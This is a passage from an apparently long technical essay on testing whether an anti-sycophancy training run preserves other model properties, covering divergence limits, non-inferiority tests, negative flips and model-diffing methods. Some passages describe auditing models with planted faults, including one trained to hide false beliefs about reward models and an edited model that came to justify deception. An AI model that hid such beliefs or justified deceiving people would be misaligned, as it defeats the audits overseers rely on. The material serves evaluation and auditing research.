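The last form sets a cap c on the fault and asks how little the model could change while meeting it. If the reference model shows the fault at a rate s above c on some prompt, the smallest possible divergence is

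D(c) = c × log(c/s) + (1 − c) × log((1 − c)/(1 − s))

and the claim is

KL(new model ‖ reference) ≤ D(c) + margin

This gives the developer a KL limit that allows for the repair. In the Great Wall example, capping agreement at 14.3% gives a D(c) of 0.448. Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction is a variant that measures distance from the ordinarily trained model instead.

A model can fail this kind of claim by improving too much. Cutting agreement to 5% requires a divergence of at least 0.70, so a model that did so would fail a claim with a cap of 14.3% and a small margin. The developer can avoid this by calculating D at the rate the new model reached. The divergence beyond D is then exactly the part within the two classes, faulty and fault-free answers.

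To calculate these divergences, a tester usually needs the probabilities that both models give to whole answers. An outside tester who sees only text can check floors, one-way limits and tables. For the within-class form, they can compare visible features such as length. They can't directly check the closest-model form.

### Choosing the reference

The copy of the model saved just before a training run is the natural reference, because comparing against it shows what changed during that run. But small losses can accumulate across runs. If ten successive runs each lower the mathematics score by 0.9 points, every run meets a requirement to lose no more than 1 point, yet the total loss is 9 points.

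Also comparing the new model with a fixed version, such as the last release the developer trusted, would reveal this. US medical device law has a similar safeguard. Under PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §360e–4*, regulators deciding whether another device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device's original version, not a version changed under a plan. Even a sycophantic old reference does little harm here, because a claim that permits changes in certain directions doesn't require the new model to copy the old one's faults.

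#### OpenAI's equal-compute comparison

Neither reference shows which part of a run caused a change, because alignment data is often mixed with a lot of other training data. In OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues dealt with this by training two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness.

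The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all tests. After correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. A claim that set a separate minimum for each test could have failed on those three, even though the average rose.

Both models had the same amount of training, so the differences must come from the replaced 5% or from chance. That 5% differed in both its conversations and its rewards, so the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on the trait reward.

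The study also shows why a developer should fix margins in advance. In everyday conversations, the model with the trait data refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the equal-compute model, a difference of 12 refusals per 1,000 conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this a meaningful relative increase. The model would fail a one-way limit with a margin of 1 percentage point but pass one with a margin of 2, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the result could get either verdict.

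An equal-compute comparison can miss damage that both models share. Suppose the starting model scores 80 on a knowledge test, the equal-compute model 76 and the new model 77. The alignment data appears to have helped by 1 point, but users who switch from the starting model to the new one get a model that scores 3 points lower. The comparison with the starting model matters more for deciding on a release because it shows what users will experience, while the equal-compute comparison helps to decide what to repair.

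Comparing only with the earlier model creates the opposite problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both the trait-trained model and the model from before reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. A score for general good behaviour fell by 0.08 in the trait-trained model and by 0.36 in the earlier one. The researchers warn that any reinforcement learning might have produced this resistance, because the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the trait data.

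An equal-compute model costs about as much to train as the new model. For a very large run, a developer could make this comparison at a smaller scale, although the effects might differ at full scale.

### A sample claim for an anti-sycophancy run

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer would set them according to how much harm each loss could do.

**Models.** The reference model is version 4.1, saved just before the run. The same margins apply to a second reference, version 4.0, the last public release. A model trained with equal compute but without the anti-sycophancy data will help find the cause of any loss.

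**Prompts.** The test uses 4,000 disputes over factual answers. The user is either right or wrong and gives either good evidence or none, with 1,000 disputes for each combination. Both models start from the same first answers. The test also includes 1,000 essays whose strengths and weaknesses teachers have listed, 3,000 factual questions and 5,000 everyday requests. None of these prompts appears in the training data.

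**Target.** When the user is wrong and offers no evidence, the model abandons at most 15% of its right answers, down from 40%.

The claim permits three changes. The model may keep its correct answers more often when the user disputes them without evidence. It may praise weak work less and point out more of the work's real faults. It may also state a disagreement in its first sentence.

**Protected properties.** The new model must meet all of these requirements:

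| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warranted updating | When the user is right and gives good evidence, the share of wrong answers it corrects falls by at most 3 points |
| Rechecking | When the user is right but gives no evidence, the share of wrong answers it corrects falls by at most 5 points |
| Fair praise | The share of the essays' real strengths that it mentions falls by at most 2 points |
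| Factual knowledge | Of the questions that the reference model reliably answers, at most 1% become wrong and 2% become abstentions |
| Instruction-following | The share of length and format instructions it follows falls by at most 1 point |
| Insults | The rate may fall, but rises by at most 0.1 points in any language variety |
| Needless refusals | The rate may fall, but rises by at most 0.5 points |
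| Length of corrections | Among accurate corrections, the share over 150 words moves by at most 5 points in either direction |

**Evidence.** Graders see the answers in random order without the models' names. The developer publishes every result with its 95% confidence interval, and a requirement counts as met only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

A reviewer outside the training team receives this claim before training begins, then examines any change the claim doesn't cover. The developer may not add such a change to the permitted list for this run.

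#### A bad version

A much weaker claim might read: "Compared with earlier models, the new model responds more appropriately to users while keeping its general abilities. Average benchmark scores changed little. Remaining differences reflect the intended improvement in honesty."

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "earlier models" | The developer can pick whichever reference makes the new model look best. |
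| "responds more appropriately" | This gives no direction of change. A model that ignores good evidence could qualify. |
| "general abilities" | This names no property, and probably leaves out warranted updating. |
| "Average benchmark scores" | The prompts may contain no disputes with a user, and an average can hide losses. |
| "changed little" | Without a margin, nobody can say what would have been too much. |
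| "Remaining differences reflect the intended improvement" | This approves every unlisted change after the fact, including damage that nobody has found yet. |

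## Testing the claim and judging changes nobody listed

After training, the developer has to show that each protected property stayed within its margin. Reports often cite "no significant difference" as proof, but this only means the results would be unsurprising if the model were equally good before and after training. A small test rarely finds a significant difference, so even a badly damaged model can pass.

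Suppose a developer asks both models the same 100 questions. The new model misses nine questions that the reference model got right, and gets three right that the reference model missed. Its score is six points lower, but the standard exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of nearly 13 points to a gain of less than 1.

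### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts by assuming that the new model is worse by at least the margin, and the model passes only if the data make this implausible. The tester calculates a confidence interval for the change in score and checks that it contains no loss as large as the margin.

An equivalence test also rules out a rise larger than the margin. The common version, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to a non-inferiority test in each direction. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) explains that, at the 5% level, two models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin on both sides.

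Most of the sample claim's requirements limit change in only one direction, so a non-inferiority test is enough for them. The length of corrections needs an equivalence test because it must not increase or decrease much.

#### An example with 2,000 questions

Both models answer the same 2,000 factual questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 1,570 | 70 | 1,640 |
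| Reference model wrong | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Total | 1,630 | 370 | 2,000 |

The change in accuracy is (60 − 70)/2,000, or −0.5 points. Only the 130 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong contribute to it, and its standard error is

√(70 + 60 − (70 − 60)²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.57 points

The 95% confidence interval is −0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.57, which runs from −1.6 to +0.6. The new model passes if the margin is 2 points and fails if it is 1 point. Failing means that the test can't rule out a loss of more than a point, not that the model has lost that much. The best estimate is still a loss of half a point.

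An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference here (p = 0.38), so a developer who relied on it would approve the model no matter what margin they had set. With 20,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.85 to −0.15. The loss would be statistically significant, but the model would still pass with a margin of 1 point. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found the same pattern in practice. Four of 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

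The claim also has to specify the confidence level. In the example, the lower end of the 90% interval is −1.4, so with a margin of 1.5 points the model would pass at 90%, but it would fail at 95%.

#### Pairing and the number of questions

Giving both models the same questions makes the test much more precise. Singh explains that the spread in a paired test depends on how often the models disagree about an item, not on how hard the benchmark is. Here they disagree 6.5% of the time. If each model had answered a different set of 2,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points and the lower limit −2.9, so the same scores would have failed even the 2-point margin.

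To use a paired test, the tester has to keep each model's result on each question and be able to match the results across models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the results for 5,000 items but did not link them across conditions, so it could not use paired tests and calls one of its equivalence claims only suggestive for that reason.

For an 80% chance of passing with a 95% interval, a paired non-inferiority test needs roughly

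7.85 × d / (margin − true loss)²

questions, where d is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. With d at 0.065 and a margin of 1 point, this comes to about 5,100 questions if the new model has lost nothing, and about 20,400 if it has really lost half a point. The number grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

If an evaluation asks 200 questions ten times each, the 2,000 results aren't independent, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) calls the mistake of treating such results as independent "pseudoreplication" and recommends first summarising each independent unit with one number. Here the unit is the question, so that means averaging the ten scores for each question and then comparing the 200 averages.

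### Setting the margin

The margin should reflect how much harm a loss would do. If a service answers a million factual questions a day, a loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong answers daily. The developer can then ask how many of these errors would matter and whether the intended improvement justifies them.

Rules of thumb based on the spread of the data don't answer that question. On the five-point rating scale in *Direct Preference Density Alignment*, a common rule of half a standard deviation would have allowed a margin of 0.44 points. The researchers chose a stricter margin of 0.25, and their interval, from 0.002 to 0.229, fell within it. The same interval would have failed with a margin of 0.2. Only a judgment about what listeners notice or care about can settle which margin is right.

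The margin should also be smaller than the smallest loss that matters. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, equal to the smallest effect it tested for. As the paper acknowledges, two conditions could differ by about 5 points and still pass its equivalence test.

A small change in the margin can reverse the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of models that differed in their internal design. Five pairs counted as equivalent when the margin was 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did when it was 0.03.

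Reporting the smallest margin the model would have passed, 1.6 points in the example, helps readers whose needs are stricter or looser than the developer's. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest passing margins alongside a 5-point margin chosen in advance. One of its comparisons passed only at 7 points and another only at 12, so the paper did not claim equivalence for either. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) similarly repeats its 5-point test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

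### Many tests at once

The new model has to meet the requirement for each of the eight protected properties in the sample claim, so no correction is needed for running eight tests. A model that breaches one requirement can pass overall only if it passes the test for that requirement by luck, and with 95% intervals the chance of that is at most about 2.5%.

The greater risk is rejecting a sound model. If a sound model has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 17% chance of passing them all. At 98% per test, that rises to 85%. Testing a claim with many requirements therefore takes more questions per requirement than testing a claim with one.

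A correction is necessary when the developer runs many tests and reports the ones that came out well. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses, is a simple choice. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, the next smallest below 0.05/11, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that test and all the remaining ones count as failures.

Searching for damage raises the opposite problem, false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, for example to 5%. But any correction also hides some real losses, such as those just too small to count as significant in OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, which found three significant declines. A developer can repeat a suspicious test on new questions, which is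 safer than dismissing a loss because it wasn't significant after the correction.

Readers also need to know which analyses the developer planned. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) labels each headline result, for example as "confirmatory" if a preregistration fixed the analysis or "exploratory" if Brom chose it after seeing the data. The labels also make failures visible, since the table includes a preregistered prediction about a retraining method that the results did not support.

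### Running the reference model twice

A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Before blaming training for the 70 lost answers, the tester should rerun the reference model on the same 2,000 questions. Suppose 50 right answers turn wrong and 50 wrong answers turn right. About 50 of the 70 losses would then have appeared without any training, leaving about 20 to explain.

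If both models sampled their answers, the confidence interval for average accuracy already accounts for the randomness of sampling. The count of changed answers includes changes caused by sampling alone, so without a second run for comparison, a tester will overestimate how much has changed.

Asking each question more times can show which questions changed. *Beyond the Mean* asked each model version 2,000 questions, ten times each, and divided the change in each question's share of right answers by an estimate of its measurement error. It counted a change as reliable only if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96. A fall from ten right answers to two is probably real, while a fall from six to five could easily be chance.

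Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but it also narrows the test. As *Generating Workflow DAGs* points out, intervals from a single run of this kind don't show how much the results would vary with sampling or with the wording of the prompt. The tester can measure the effect of wording by giving the reference model a paraphrase of each question.

Training is also random. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two models with the same design but different random seeds differed significantly in their loss. Testing whether a training method preserves knowledge therefore requires several training runs, although a claim about one finished model can be tested on that model alone.

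### Negative flips

The 70 lost answers are negative flips, questions that the reference model got right and the new model got wrong. Researchers report the rate of negative flips either as a share of all questions (70/2,000, or 3.5%) or as a share of the questions that the reference model got right (70/1,640, or 4.3%).

The two definitions give very different results when the reference model is weak. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) uses the first. In its comparison of Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5 on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 30.0%, and the negative flip rate was only 2.0%. But the old model had few right answers, and the new one got about 59% of those wrong. The second definition is better for a preservation claim because it measures the share of previously correct answers that training destroyed.

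Neither rate distinguishes a wrong answer from an abstention if the scoring only records right and wrong. After training against fabrication, the developer should count wrong answers and abstentions separately, as in the before-and-after table.

#### Flips between versions

Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of several open models on the same tasks. They found many negative flips, where an answer goes from right to wrong, even when average performance barely changed. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on a test of everyday language understanding rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers were negative flips. Negative flips were generally more common when the new version's overall gain was small.

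They then trained the new model to imitate the old one wherever the new model predicted the wrong next token, and to keep its own predictions elsewhere. On that test, negative flips fell to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. But when the old model was the very weak Phi 1 and the task was school mathematics, the same method lowered the new model's accuracy by three points.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when a new model can't give the right answer, it should at least repeat the old model's mistake, because users may have learned to work around it. This makes sense for some software, but it conflicts with training against fabrication. If a measure that counts every change between wrong answers as an inconsistency were applied to free-form answers, it would penalise a model for replacing an invented date with "I don't know".

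#### Predicting flips

If developers could predict negative flips, they could check the riskiest answers by hand or send those questions to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether any signal can predict these flips, using six updates of open models and six benchmarks. It scored each signal by AUC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

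On multiple-choice academic questions, the new model's confidence predicted flips well among questions the old model got right, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 for the five main updates. But in use, nobody knows in advance which questions the old model got right, and across all questions the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63. For code and harder mathematics, measures of how far the update had moved the model's token probabilities, including KL divergence, helped more often, but not for every update. Combining signals rarely predicted flips better than the best single signal.

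Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model had mixed results. In one update on coding problems, this caught 29.4% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Two other cases that Sheng and Lu describe showed no clear gain, because the old model also replaced some of the new model's right answers with wrong ones. A large KL divergence on a prompt is therefore a reason to read the answer, but not a reliable sign that it got worse.

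#### When a flip matters

Scattered flips on questions the reference model only sometimes got right are usually tolerable if gains balance them. Flips concentrated in one subject are more serious. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 questions are about drug doses. At the average rate, three or four of the 70 flips would be on these questions. If 20 are, and all 60 gains are on questions about films and sport, accuracy on doses has fallen by 20 points while the overall average has fallen by half a point.

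A single flip can matter if the error is dangerous or if a company's software depends on the answer. Developers can keep a list of prompts where this is the case and require the new model to get every one right on repeated runs. They can also vary the prompts in ways whose effect on the correct answer is known, for example by changing a name that should make no difference. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applied this method to three updates of text classifiers and found 16 behavioural regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The updates could introduce faults even while preserving overall performance.

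### Looking for changes nobody foresaw

These tests cover only properties that someone thought to protect. The best argument for the identity rule was that it also catches changes nobody foresaw. A developer can keep that benefit by comparing the two models' answers to a wide range of ordinary prompts and investigating the differences, without requiring the answers to be identical.

Reading thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method with five steps:

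1. Sort the prompts into groups with similar content, and have both models answer every prompt freely under the same settings.
2. Set aside some prompts in each group. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers to the others, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give a second language model that description, a prompt that was set aside and one answer, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 which model's described behaviour the answer fits better.
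4. Keep the description only if these scores separate the two models' answers better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.
5. Check whether the description also works on other groups of prompts, and summarise the themes that recur.

The third step matters most because a language model asked for differences will always produce some. Each description costs about 9 cents to write and test, so the 200 used for each model comparison below would cost about $18.

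Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds known changes by instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. They repeated this four times for each persona. In every run, at least one description drawn from prompts about other subjects identified the persona, and on average 65% of those descriptions did. This was a fairly easy test, since an instruction attached to every prompt can affect every answer, while a side effect of training may appear only occasionally.

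They then examined three real changes to models. The table shows how many descriptions survived testing, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values (of 135) | Text to complete (of 50) | Common misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

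The edits were supposed to change only ten facts in a Llama model, but the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, Albania's capital, so the edits had probably affected other responses. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the personality prompts showed almost no change.

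After unlearning meant to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter, a Llama model more often left text incomplete, gave people the wrong roles or filled gaps with vague inventions. These effects were mild, and even the best description distinguished the unlearned model from the original with an AUC of only 0.644. The zero for personality prompts suggests that the unlearning caused no large change there, but it can't prove that nothing changed, for the same reason that a non-significant result can't.

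Some unexpected changes are welcome. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was supposed to get better at reasoning, but it also became more honest and rejected harm more consistently. Pope and colleagues suspect that these changes came from DeepSeek's own training on human feedback.

A description that passes the test may still be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences that only have to distinguish the models when taken together. The method also examines typical answers to single prompts, so it can miss rare failures and problems that develop over a long conversation.

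### Comparing the methods

Other methods look for differences in a model's internal features or its token probabilities. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on answers to 1,000 prompts from real chats. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences. In another, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the reader's internal activations into recognisable features, showing which occur more often with one model's answers.

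Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language model's plainest description of this applied to only 17 of 500 separate prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all 17. Only the language-model method also found that the trained model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Both methods missed a planted fault in a Gemma model, which had learned to assume that the user was a woman. They missed it largely because of the test prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption, and even on those, the trained and original models each made it less than 7% of the time. An identity rule tested on the same prompts would have been no more likely to reveal the fault.

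Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where two versions of a Gemini model disagreed most, as measured by KL divergence. They mainly found differences in formatting, such as whether a heading used hash marks or bold type. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) learned more from token probabilities by counting which tokens training had made more likely across many unrelated texts. They tested this on a Llama model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and trained to hide them. One pass found tokens connected with at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. But a list of tokens only hints at a behaviour, and many of the beliefs left no recognisable trace.

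*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the internal features of two models directly. The researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals, which they had not known to look for. However, most of the features their method flagged did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and a feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model appeared in only four of five runs. The method also performed poorly in early trials on a model and its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a developer usually needs after a training run.

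*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that some false alarms occur because current feature methods can't distinguish a concept added by training from an existing one that the model now represents differently. It recommends treating such findings as hypotheses.

| Method | What it needs | Example of a success | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model compares answers | Text from both models | Harmful advice in 3.4% of cases | Assumption about the user's gender |
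| Reader model's features | Text, plus an open model to read it | More mathematical notation in a new Gemini version | The same assumption, and much shorter answers |
| The two models' own features | Internal activations | Copyright refusals | Some features in some runs |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from both models, and usually a shared set of tokens | Traces of at least 17 of 52 planted beliefs | Up to two thirds of those beliefs |

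A developer with full access should start with the language-model method, because its findings are the easiest to read and check, and then use token probabilities to find changes that rarely appear in answers. The prompts matter at least as much as the method. They should include everyday chats, requests from companies that build on the model, subjects close to the training data, and questions where the user's gender, dialect or beliefs could affect the answer.

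#### Setting off the alarm

Measures of difference, such as KL divergence or the share of changed answers, are still useful for deciding where to look. The reference model's second run shows how much difference to expect by chance. If the difference is larger than that, someone should read the answers, but the model shouldn't fail for that reason.

The alarm is most informative on prompts that no permitted change covers. For example, we expect training against sycophancy to cause large differences in feedback on essays but not in translations. Separating the two kinds of prompts also keeps intended changes from setting off the alarm at every release.

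### What to do with an unlisted change

A change is unlisted if it is neither permitted nor covered by a test of a protected property. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a "screen-and-verify" workflow for their own findings, in which a broad search supplies leads and separate tests check them. A developer can extend this workflow to a release decision in three steps.

To reproduce a suspected change, the tester writes new prompts that should bring it out, runs the new model once and the reference model twice, and measures how often the behaviour appears. Where counting is possible, a simple count is better than a language model's judgement. When both of Kempf and colleagues' methods indicated that a new Gemini version used more tables, the researchers counted and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Vague impressions, such as the expert testers' doubts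 about the GPT-4o update, should be tested the same way.

Reviewers outside the training team should judge an unlisted change against the developer's written standard of behaviour. Many developers publish one, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The reviewers should ask whether the new behaviour would be acceptable if the model had always behaved that way, so that they don't favour the old behaviour merely because it came first. If the standard doesn't cover the case, the developer has to extend it and give reasons that would apply equally to the reference model.

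**Accept, repair or withdraw.** The decision depends on how badly the behaviour violates the standard, how often it occurs and whether the developer understands the cause. These invented cases might follow the sample anti-sycophancy run:

| Unlisted change | Written standard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tables appear in 14% of everyday answers, up from 1% | Allows either format | Accept, and warn companies whose software reads the answers |
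| Medical answers omit urgent advice in 4% of cases, up from 1% | Requires urgent advice | Repair before release |
| The model often justifies deceiving other people, and nobody knows why | Forbids it | Withdraw the model and keep the reference model in service |

If the developer accepts a change that it hadn't listed, it should publish the change, label it as unlisted, explain why it accepted it, and add a test for it to the next claim.

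A repair usually means more training, which can cause new side effects. The repaired model has to pass every test of the claim again, against the original reference model and on fresh prompts, because the team has now seen the old ones. The team also has to rerun the broad comparison. If the new training restores urgent medical advice by making the model tell everyone with a headache to call an ambulance, the model will still pass a test that only counts omissions.
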